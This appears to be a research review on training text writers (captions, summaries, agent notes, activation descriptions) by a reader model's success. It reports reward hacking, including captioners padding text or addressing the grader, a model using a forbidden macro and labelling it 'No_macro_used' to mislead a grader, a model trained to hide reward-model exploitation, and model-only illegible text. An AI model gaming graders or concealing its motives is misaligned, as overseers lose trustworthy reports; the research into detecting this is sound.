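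### Reasoning traces that train models well

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found that the reasoning traces that were best for training models were the ones people liked least. They used questions about careers. Given a list of jobs and dates, for example, a model had to name the other employer someone worked for while at a certain university. The researchers trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of trace:

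- traces written by DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model;
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words;
- explanations of the same reasoning, written afterwards;
- short traces built by a program and correct by construction, which named the relation between the dates and quoted the relevant fact.

Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and training on the program's correct traces gave the lowest. Bhambri and colleagues show the R1 results only as a bar chart, but they list accuracies for some of the other training data, including deliberately wrong traces paired with the right answer.

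| Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two smallest models did worse with correct traces than with no traces. Wrong traces did not have the same advantage with the larger Llama model, and their advantage was inconsistent on two other sets of questions.

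One hundred people then rated the traces, 25 for each kind. Each person saw five questions with the model's answer and its trace, and gave ratings from 1 to 5. The papers label the figures below as medians, but values such as 3.48 are probably averages.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
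| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated R1 traces worst on every measure. They rated the correct traces easiest to understand, but reported less effort with the summaries and explanations.

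*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a second paper by the same researchers, reports the same user study, with the same design and ratings, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence. Its introduction mentions 125 participants, but its methods section describes 100.

Length may explain much of the difference in ratings. The example R1 traces are each more than 200 words long, while a correct trace is two sentences long and quotes the fact that contains the answer. People also rated the traces without having to use them for anything, and people can think they understand something when they don't.

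A trace's usefulness as training data also differs from its usefulness to a reader. A model trained on R1 traces learns to write long working of its own, and its answers may improve because of this extra working. A reader of a finished trace has only the text. A trace could therefore be excellent training data but of little use to a person or model reading it. Transfer utility, the measure Roytburg and colleagues proposed, tests how useful traces are to readers, but only with model readers.

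Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people's understanding of reasoning traces instead of asking for ratings. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced the later one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions in which they had to pick the influential sentence out of four.

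Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a technical background did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. Even when at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the earlier one that gave the distance. Removing that one probably made no difference because the problem still stated the distance.

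The test therefore measures something narrower than whether people can follow a trace. Someone could understand all the arithmetic and still not know which remark led the model to phrase its next sentence as it did. Levy and colleagues also gave the test only to people, so their results do not show that a model reader would do better.

### Texts that models can use and people cannot

Some texts are hard for people to read because someone has shortened them for a model. Developers pay for each token a model processes, so they compress long prompts. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026) explains how LLMLingua, a widely used program, does this. A small language model estimates how predictable each token is, and the program deletes the most predictable ones on the assumption that they carry little information. "On Tuesday the product team moved the launch to June 9" might become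 "Tuesday product team moved launch June 9".

People can read that example as easily as a model can, but a long passage with most of its words missing is much harder for them to read. *LLMLingua* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, reports that large models can restore compressed prompts effectively. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a method in which models write compact strings that other models can interpret but people cannot.

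Models can also understand text that looks like random noise. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for strings with the same meaning as an ordinary sentence but none of its grammar. A program generated candidates, and the researchers kept the string that several models were most likely to translate back into the original. A range of models could answer questions from such strings alone. Models trained on instructions in this form did about as well as models trained on ordinary instructions.

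Given this result, an outside reader's success shows only that the text is not a private code between the writer and one particular model. The text could still rely on something that many language models share and people lack.

The evidence on reasoning traces is weaker. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 often wrote gibberish while answering graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, rather than a person, graded how illegible each trace was. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with R1 hosted by a different company and reported the results in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*.

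| | Original company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1 was easier to read and more accurate in the second experiment, so the first company had probably set the model up badly. About 70% of the most illegible traces had ended in wrong answers. On the questions that produced those traces, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the first company and 48% with the second.

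Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that the paper did not support some of its claims with good evidence. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning might still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more. Researchers could test this by cutting off the trace where it becomes illegible and seeing whether the model does worse, but nostalgebraist did not try that.

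Strange wording may not be useful to any reader, human or model. A commenter on the blog post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a phrase from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is more efficient than English, partly because it repeats a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human style.

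### Causes of the disagreement

Readers can disagree about a text because they already know different things. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that look up passages and give them to a model along with a question. They call a passage useful to a model if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it. They tested four models, and the table shows the accuracy of two on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

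| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Top 20 search results | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Top 20 plus passages chosen by people | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| Only passages chosen by people | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Only passages useful to this model | 80.3% | 82.2% |

Each model did best with passages useful to it, second best with passages people had chosen, and worst with passages useful to a different model. On two of the three sets of questions, only about half of the passages people had chosen were useful to a given model.

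Two features of the method exaggerate these differences. The last row is high partly because Zhang and colleagues picked those passages by checking that they led the model to the right answer. Their definition also means that a question the model can already answer has no useful passages. If a second model is given the first model's list, it probably gets no passages for such a question, even if it badly needs help. Some of the failure to transfer is therefore due to what the first model knew rather than how well the second can read.

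The people in this study labelled passages as relevant but did not use them to answer questions, so the study compares human judgement with model performance rather than two readers doing the same task. The passages people chose were still the safest choice for an unfamiliar model. The Qwen models had more useful passages in common with each other than with Llama, so testing a text on a model from the writer's own family is a weak test of whether it will be useful to models from other families.

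Length affects both people and models, but in different ways. In Pu and colleagues' study, students needed more than twice as long to answer questions from an article as from a summary. People found R1's long traces tiring, while Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces tended to help weak models more. A long trace that works towards an answer may help a model, but the same amount of irrelevant text distracts it. In the table above, adding 20 search results to the passages people had chosen lowered Llama's accuracy from 70.5% to 61.2%.

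Style is harder to separate from content. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. Among the passages people had chosen, those that were useful to a model also had lower perplexity for it, even when other passages contained similar evidence. This suggests that some wording is easier for models to use, as it is for people, but the researchers did not rewrite passages to change only the style. The unnatural strings show that models can use text without normal grammar, but no experiment appears to have reordered the same sentences and tested both people and models on the result.

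A model can also learn associations that people do not share. In one of Bhambri and colleagues' examples, a model trained on wrong traces had to name a man's other employer. Its trace cited his work at a Royal Air Force college, which was irrelevant, but the model then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". A person who relied on the trace would have been misled. The model had learned to write a wrong trace followed by a right answer. It may have ignored the trace, since Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between trace accuracy and answer accuracy. Training can also create wording that carries information to a model, whether or not anyone intends it.

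### Tasks on which people and models agree

The best evidence that model readers agree with people comes from questions about the details of news articles. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, a model reader ranked summarization programs much as people's results did, although it did no better than counting words. For choosing tags and rating similarity, eight programs are too few to show whether a model reader agrees with people.

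Human and model readers agree only weakly on how useful explanations are. GEN-U was only loosely associated with whether people could answer a question. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations also helped people predict a model's answers much less than they helped model readers do so.

The most encouraging result for step-by-step solutions comes from OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, where training against a small model also made solutions to grade-school math problems easier for people to check. There seem to be no comparable tests of transfer utility, so it is unknown whether people can also continue the traces that weak models can. There also seems to be no study in which people and models answer the same questions from the same compressed prompts or retrieved passages.

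*ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, provides some of the materials needed to compare human and model readers. A language model wrote comprehension questions that people could answer from the summary alone, and three medical annotators chose the best ones. Participants answered them after reading either an expert's summary or one tailored to their own questions. Researchers could give a model the same summaries and questions, test both people and the model with and without the text, and compare the gains for each summary.

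## Training writers on the reader's success

When researchers use a downstream score as a training reward, and not only for evaluation, the writer changes in whatever way raises the score. It may learn to write more useful texts or to exploit a weakness in the test.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. For each source, the writer produces a group of texts and the reader attempts the task with each of them. In GRPO, a version that several of the studies below use, text i with reward r_i gets an advantage of

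A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a writer produces four summaries of the same meeting, and the reader uses them to answer 10, 12, 14 and 16 of 20 questions correctly. The mean is 13, so the last two summaries become more likely. The calculation is the same whether the best summary scored higher because it included the launch date or because it was twice as long. Over thousands of sources, the writer will learn a habit that usually raises the score a little, even if it makes the texts worse.

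Subtracting the no-text baseline doesn't change any summary's advantage here. If the reader can answer 8 of the 20 questions unaided, all four scores and their mean fall by 8. The choice of questions matters much more, because a question that the reader can always answer unaided adds the same credit to every summary and provides no training signal for the writer.

In most of these studies, the writer is trained while the reader stays fixed. The reader therefore can't learn a new convention from the writer, as it could if both were trained together. But the writer can still adapt to the reader's quirks, so the reader doesn't count as an outside reader.

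### Image captions

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained an image captioner this way. The writer was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts both images and text, and the reader was a text-only model of similar size. The training works as follows:

1. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at each image and writes multiple-choice questions with answers.
2. A filter removes unsuitable questions.
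3. The writer sees the image, but not the questions, and produces a group of captions.
4. The reader sees one caption at a time and answers questions about the image.
5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward, and GRPO updates the writer.

For a caption c, the reward is

R(c) = (1/N) · Σ 1[L(c, q_k) = a_k], summed over N questions drawn from those about the image

Here L(c, q_k) is the reader's answer to question q_k and a_k is the correct answer. The reader tends to favour certain answer positions, so a program shuffles the options each time.

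The filter keeps a question only if a model V answers it correctly with the image I and incorrectly without it:

V(q, I) = a and V(q) ≠ a

The first condition removes many questions that are too hard or are labeled with the wrong answer. The second removes questions that anyone could answer from general knowledge or from the wording. V is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model the writer starts from, so every remaining question is one the writer could already answer from the image before training. The training therefore mostly teaches the writer to report what it can already see. About 75,000 images still had questions after filtering.

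Xing and colleagues tested the captions by having a text-only model use them to answer questions from eleven benchmarks. They also trained two captioners on grades from a judge instead of on a reader's answers.

| Captioner | Reader's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9% |
| Trained on grades from UnifiedReward | 38.4% |
| Trained on grades from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3% |
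| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3% |

The CapRL captioner matched a model 24 times its size. The writer learned to exploit biases in both judges. UnifiedReward, a model trained to grade images and text, gave higher scores to short captions, and the writer ended up producing only the word ":description". The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and the writer filled its captions with material irrelevant to the image.

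This test closely resembles the reward, and its reader was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. Better evidence comes from using the captions to train new models that take images as input. On one set of a million images, the new models averaged 56.7 over twelve benchmarks with the original captions and 58.7 with CapRL's. On another set, the average rose from 57.1 to 59.9. These gains don't depend on the training reader's ability to decode the captions. However, good training data isn't always easy for people to read, as with reasoning traces.

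Training the writer takes few questions. With 20,000 images and one question for each, its captions raised a reader's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%. Using two or three questions per image raised it only to 48.5%. Since the writer isn't given the question, it has to describe the whole image.

### Length and false details

CapRL's reward measures coverage, so a false statement costs nothing unless a question exposes it.

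A writer can even gain by guessing. Suppose it is unsure of a detail, such as the colour of a distant car, and its best guess has probability p of being right. If the caption leaves the colour out, the reader answers a question about it correctly with probability g. If the caption states the guess and the reader believes it, that probability becomes p. When a fraction s of the questions are about the colour, stating the guess changes the expected reward by

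s · (p − g)

With four options and a reader that picks at random, g is 0.25. A guess that is wrong 60% of the time has p = 0.40, so including it raises the expected reward. R(c) also has no penalty for length, so the writer has a reason to include many such guesses.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, list verbosity and hallucination (false details) among the general problems of reinforcement learning for captions, but their main argument about hallucination concerns CapRL's question-answering reward. In a training run they show, the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less correct in the later stages. They attribute this to the writer learning to answer the questions while inventing details that no question covered.

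They measured a much smaller effect in the finished CapRL model. They split captions into single claims and had a model check each claim against the image. The average correctness score was 67.8 for the untrained model and 66.9 for CapRL. CapRL scored lower on seven of nine datasets but about two points higher on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts.

The evidence on length is clearer. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that CapRL's captions were about three times as long as the untrained model's. If the share of true claims stays near two thirds while a caption triples in length, the number of false claims triples too.

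Whether the longer captions are better overall depends on the judge. In CapArena, a model judges captions against those from other models. Ye and colleagues report that CapRL training lowered the score from −34.0 to −50.6, while Tang and colleagues report that it raised the score from −6.9 to 17.6. The two teams gave the same untrained model very different scores, so they must have set up the comparison differently.

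Other caption rewards have different side effects. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that training on a judge's overall grade quickly reduced hallucination, but partly because the captions left out more facts. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Dong and colleagues rewarded captions for claims that a model could verify in the video, with extra credit for claims that also appeared in a reference caption. Unless credit for verified claims missing from the reference was capped, the writer could raise its reward by adding true but redundant details.

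Tang and colleagues combined two rewards, one for answering questions and one for the correctness of each claim, with 95% of the weight on correctness. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with the combination and with each reward alone, then compared the results. The last two columns use OCRBench, a test of reading text in images.

| Reward | ChartQA, reader's accuracy | ChartQA, correctness | OCRBench, reader's accuracy | OCRBench, correctness |
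|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Answering questions | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness made the captions much less informative on OCRBench, presumably because a writer can avoid errors by saying less. Rewarding only answers did not consistently increase hallucination, which again suggests the problem is real but modest. Rewarding both improved all four scores.

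*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CapRL, adds a length penalty to stop the writer from producing very long or repetitive text to cover more answers. The penalty starts only at 2,048 tokens, so it would not shorten an ordinary caption. Ye and colleagues instead rewarded correct claims, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. Their captions were less than half as long as CapRL's and did far better in CapArena. But a reader answered 75.0% of questions correctly from them, compared with 82.6% from CapRL's.

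### Picking a time series out of a line-up

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a patient's heart rate each minute or a river's flow each day. A written description of one is sometimes more useful to people than a chart. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study in which neonatal intensive care staff chose better treatments from written summaries than from graphs.

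Their own captioner, again based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, sees a line chart and describes it. The reader, a text-only model with 14 billion parameters, gets the description and four series as lists of numbers, and must pick the one described. The three distractors are real series of the same length whose mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum are closest to those of the true series. To cancel out any preference for a position, the reader chooses four times, with the true series in each position once. For K candidates, the reward for caption c is proportional to

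acc(c) = (1/K) · Σ 1[the reader picks position p when the true series is there], summed over p = 1 to K

Making distractors by shuffling, reversing or cutting up the true series did not work, because the reader could find the original 72.5% of the time without a caption, compared with 25% by guessing.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with two others, using the same starting model for the writer and the same 14-billion-parameter model to supply the reward. One was a judge's grade from 1 to 10. The other followed CapRL, using questions that a vision-language model wrote from the charts. A program checked the 95,329 questions against the data, and 27.9% passed. Another 21.5% were paired with the wrong answer, and the rest were ambiguous, wrong or impossible to answer from the data.

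The table shows results on two benchmarks, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench. Identification measures how accurately two outside readers pick the described series out of four. Entailment is the share of reference captions that follow from the model's caption, as judged by another model.

| Training | BEDTime, identification | BEDTime, entailment | CaTS-Bench, identification | CaTS-Bench, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
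| None | 0.550 | 0.296 | 0.751 | 0.352 |
| Imitating a 72B model's captions | 0.570 | 0.281 | 0.760 | 0.408 |
| Answering questions, as in CapRL | 0.448 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.299 |
| Judge's grade | 0.544 | 0.118 | 0.694 | 0.033 |
| Identification (LineupRL) | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.611 |

The captioner trained on questions improved at that task, raising the reader's accuracy on questions about new charts from 28.7% to 61.9%. But its captions became worse than the untrained model's for identifying a series. Nearly all the surviving questions (99.4%) had four time intervals as options, and most asked only which interval contained the highest or lowest point. The reader can answer these from a caption that gives no values. One caption mentions 21 points in time but no values, and reports the drops from time 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 separately.

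This is not a fair test of every question-answering reward. The instructions told the question writer to avoid exact values because the charts did not label them, so the questions were bound to be narrow. The trained captions were still of some use. When Zhang and colleagues had a program forecast each series from its caption alone, the forecasts were worse with empty or shuffled captions. The captions trained on questions gave worse forecasts than the untrained model's captions on two datasets, similar ones on a third and much better ones on a fourth.

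Training on the judge's grade failed more obviously. By the end, 99.9% of the captions closed with a paragraph addressed to the grader, for instance claiming that the description was precise and complete. These paragraphs made up 44% of the text.

Another experiment kept the identification task but changed the distractors. One captioner trained with the closest series as distractors, and another trained with random series of the same length. The first row gives the training reader's accuracy, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next two rows are averages over the two benchmarks.

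| | Closest series | Random series |
|---|---|---|
| Training reader's accuracy above chance | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| Identification by outside readers | 0.797 | 0.704 |
| Entailment | 0.506 | 0.354 |
| Forecasting error, relative to the first column | 1.00 | 1.21 |

The captioner with the higher reward wrote worse captions because its reader had an easier task. Suppose a series starts at 68, falls to 16 halfway through and recovers to 30. Random distractors might run from 0 to 1 or from 2,000 to 5,000, so the reader can find the right series from the caption "the values are between about 16 and 68". If all four candidates have about that range and a similar average, the same caption doesn't help the reader choose. The writer then has to describe when the low point comes and what happens afterwards. Training can reward the writer only for details that affect the reader's choice.

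The task can also be too hard. With eight candidates instead of four, entailment dropped and forecasting error rose by 11%. With readers of 3 or 7 billion parameters, entailment was no better than before training. In both cases the reader made more mistakes even with good captions, so the reward became noisier. Each variant was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

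Even a well-designed line-up lets some errors through. If the caption puts the low point at 12 instead of 16, the reader will still choose correctly as long as no distractor fits better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not guarantee each statement is correct, and advise checking captions against the data before making important decisions.

### Summaries of what a student knows

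When the reader's task is to predict future events, nobody has to write special questions or choose distractors. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) apply this to education in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*. The writer sees a student's past answers and summarizes what the student knows. The reader sees only the summary and predicts whether the student will answer new questions correctly. They call the summary a bottleneck because all the information has to pass through it.

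Let S be the summary, Y a set of questions the writer has not seen, g(q, S) the reader's prediction for question q, and c_q whether the student got it right. The reward in their training experiment is

R(S) = (1/|Y|) · Σ 1[g(q, S) = c_q], summed over the questions q in Y

The general method can also penalize long summaries or require certain sections, such as one on misconceptions.

A summary can be more useful to a model than the data behind it. Gemma-3-12B predicted a simulated student's new answers with 63% accuracy when given the student's raw past answers. Its accuracy rose to 79% when it first summarized those answers and then predicted from the summary alone. Writing the summary created usable information because the model no longer had to find the pattern while making each prediction. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 87% with both methods.

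Berthon and van der Schaar trained Gemma-3-12B as the writer, with the larger Gemma-3-27B as a fixed reader. They used 800 simulated students, each with a known set of mastered skills and consistent misconceptions, such as getting every multiplication by 9 wrong. The writer summarized each student from 50 answers, and the reader used the summary to predict 20 more. On 200 new students, the reader soon made more accurate predictions from the trained writer's summaries than from GPT-4o's.

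Because the students were simulated, the researchers could also check whether the summaries were true. GPT-5 compared each summary with the student's actual skills and misconceptions. During training, the summaries became more specific, better calibrated and more accurate about which skills the student had mastered. But detection of misconceptions did not improve significantly, and the summaries contained about as many invented misconceptions as before.

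The reward may explain the difference. If a misconception affects only one of the 20 questions, describing it correctly can raise the reward by at most 0.05, while misjudging a whole skill such as division can lower it by several times as much. A vague description may also get nearly the same reward as an exact one. One simulated student had mastered subtraction but made mistakes with negative numbers, the number 6 and carrying in addition. The summary listed subtraction as a weakness, "especially with negative results", and included trouble multiplying "by 6 or 7". It left out the carrying problem and described the student as excelling at addition. A reader could predict many answers from this summary, but a teacher who relied on it might teach the wrong topic.

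This is still some of the better evidence that training on a reader's success can make a text more accurate, since the predictions and the summaries' match with the facts improved together. However, the arithmetic students were simulated, and a model checked the summaries against the facts. Berthon and van der Schaar intend the summaries for teachers but did not test whether teachers could use them.

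### Notes that agents write for themselves

An AI agent working on a long task can fill its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. It then has to summarize its work, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. The same model writes and reads the summary, so training changes how it does both.

The quality of these notes affects how many tasks an agent solves. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept one agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best. It solved 50.5% with its own summaries, so an agent is not necessarily the best writer of its own summaries.

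Li and colleagues then trained agents to write summaries and solve tasks, using the same reward for both, based only on whether the agent completes the task. They did not reward summary quality separately, because a hand-made measure might miss details that the agent needs later. For example, if a summary omits a file path, the agent may fail many steps later. The table shows the share of tasks that one model, GLM-4.5-Air, completed on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model could summarize its history in all three cases.

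| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Solving tasks with summaries, but not writing them | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Solving tasks and writing summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench came from learning to work with summaries. Learning to write them added 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench, learning to write summaries accounted for nearly all the improvement. Developers have used the method to train a much larger model, GLM-5.2.

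When Li and colleagues trained the model to write summaries, the summaries grew longer and more detailed, although one might expect such training to make them shorter and more cryptic. Without that training, the summaries grew shorter. The researchers also report that the trained summaries were more faithful to the agent's history and more useful for continuing the task.

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone has trouble teaching a model to take notes. They trained an agent to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens while holding at most 20,000 in context. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and before training only about 6% of the agent's attempts contained valid notes. So they had a larger model insert notes into successful attempts, and trained the agent to imitate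 about 6,000 of these attempts. Accuracy was 42.4% with imitation alone, 57.5% with reinforcement learning alone, and 66.3% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

Their reward is

R = λ_F · F + F · (Y + λ_M · M + λ_C · [1 − (Y − p)²])

F is 1 if the answer is in the right format and shows no sign of an attempt to trick the grader, and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the answer is correct, M is 1 if the notes are valid, and p is the agent's stated confidence. The λ terms are weights. For M to be 1, the agent must write at least one note before each reset and fewer than five in total, do some new work before each note, and not repeat itself too closely. These rules concern when the agent takes notes and how much the notes overlap, so a false note, or one that only the agent could understand, would pass.

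Some developers train a separate model to write an agent's notes. *SUMONE* (2026) compared two rewards for a small summarizer of this kind. One was based on a judge's opinion of the summary, and the other was based on reconstruction, which directly rewards preserving information. The reconstruction reward worked better at a similar level of compression.

There is little evidence on whether people can read notes trained in these ways. The longer summaries in CompactionRL are mildly encouraging, as is the MEMENTO agent's initial training to imitate another model's notes. But length and origin are weak evidence of how easily a person could follow the final text. Neither team appears to have asked people to use the notes alone to continue an agent's task, or even to say what it had done so far.

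## Descriptions of a model's internal state scored by reconstruction

A reader can also try to rebuild what the text describes, a task that needs no questions or distractors. In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a method of this kind, the natural language autoencoder, for describing the internal states of language models. One model describes an internal state in words, a second model (the reader) reconstructs the state from those words, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original. Most of the caption and summary experiments instead kept the reader fixed.

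### From an activation to words and back

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 numbers. A natural language autoencoder describes the whole list at one token, whereas the neuron descriptions discussed earlier each covered a single number across many passages.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the writer and the reader from copies of the model they want to study. The training works as follows:

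1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The writer receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token, and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens.
3. The reader, a copy cut off at the same layer, sees only z and produces R(z), its estimate of h.
4. The reader adjusts its weights to reduce the error, while reinforcement learning makes the writer's low-error descriptions more likely.

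Both models train to reduce the loss

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

where ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and E averages over activations and descriptions. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reader's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. The average is the best fixed guess without a description, so the denominator is the no-text baseline's error, and the FVE is the share of that error that the description removes. This is a normalized gain like the one Mayne and colleagues used for self-explanations.

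The loss does not require z to be readable or true. Training was unstable when the writer and reader started as plain copies of the model, because the writer had never received an activation in place of a token and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The writer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reader to produce the activations from the summaries.

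During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the writer close to the style of the summaries. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a measure of how far the writer's next-token probabilities have moved since the initial fine-tuning. In outline, the writer maximizes

−E[‖h − R(z)‖²] − β · KL(W ‖ W₀)

where W is the writer's current distribution over tokens, W₀ is its distribution after the initial fine-tuning, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the cost of drifting.

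The initial fine-tuning typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. In some early runs without the initial fine-tuning, the descriptions became garbled even though the FVE increased. The later descriptions are readable mainly because training started from the fine-tuned model and the penalty limited how far it moved from there. However, the summaries used in the initial fine-tuning are Claude's guesses about what another model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

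### True themes and false details

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's internal state at the end of that line, before it had written any of the next one, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". But the description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

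Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into claims about the text and check each one. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about particular names or details, and the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the writer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such an error may lower the reconstruction score only slightly, because a reader that learns the text is about Korean royal history can already produce roughly the right activation.

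They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved with training, even though true claims helped reconstruction more on average. Repetition was a better guide to whether a claim was true, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

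Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on reconstruction for 500 iterations, then added a judge to the reward for 50 more. The judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The share of true claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and hedged, much as captions became less informative when Tang and colleagues rewarded only correctness. The judge can check only claims about the text, so this training does not directly reward accurate claims about the model's own processing.

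### Use in audits

The descriptions have helped investigators despite containing false details. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

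In another case, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task ruled out macros, but the model used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Anyone reading the code could see that the variable's value was wrong, so the descriptions added only the motive, which is the hardest part to check.

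Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, agents that could read descriptions of its internal state succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

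This is a large improvement, but the agents still failed most of the time. The result also depended on the layer, because descriptions from a later layer named some of the model's individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They added no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because it included documents about the biases that agents often found almost immediately.

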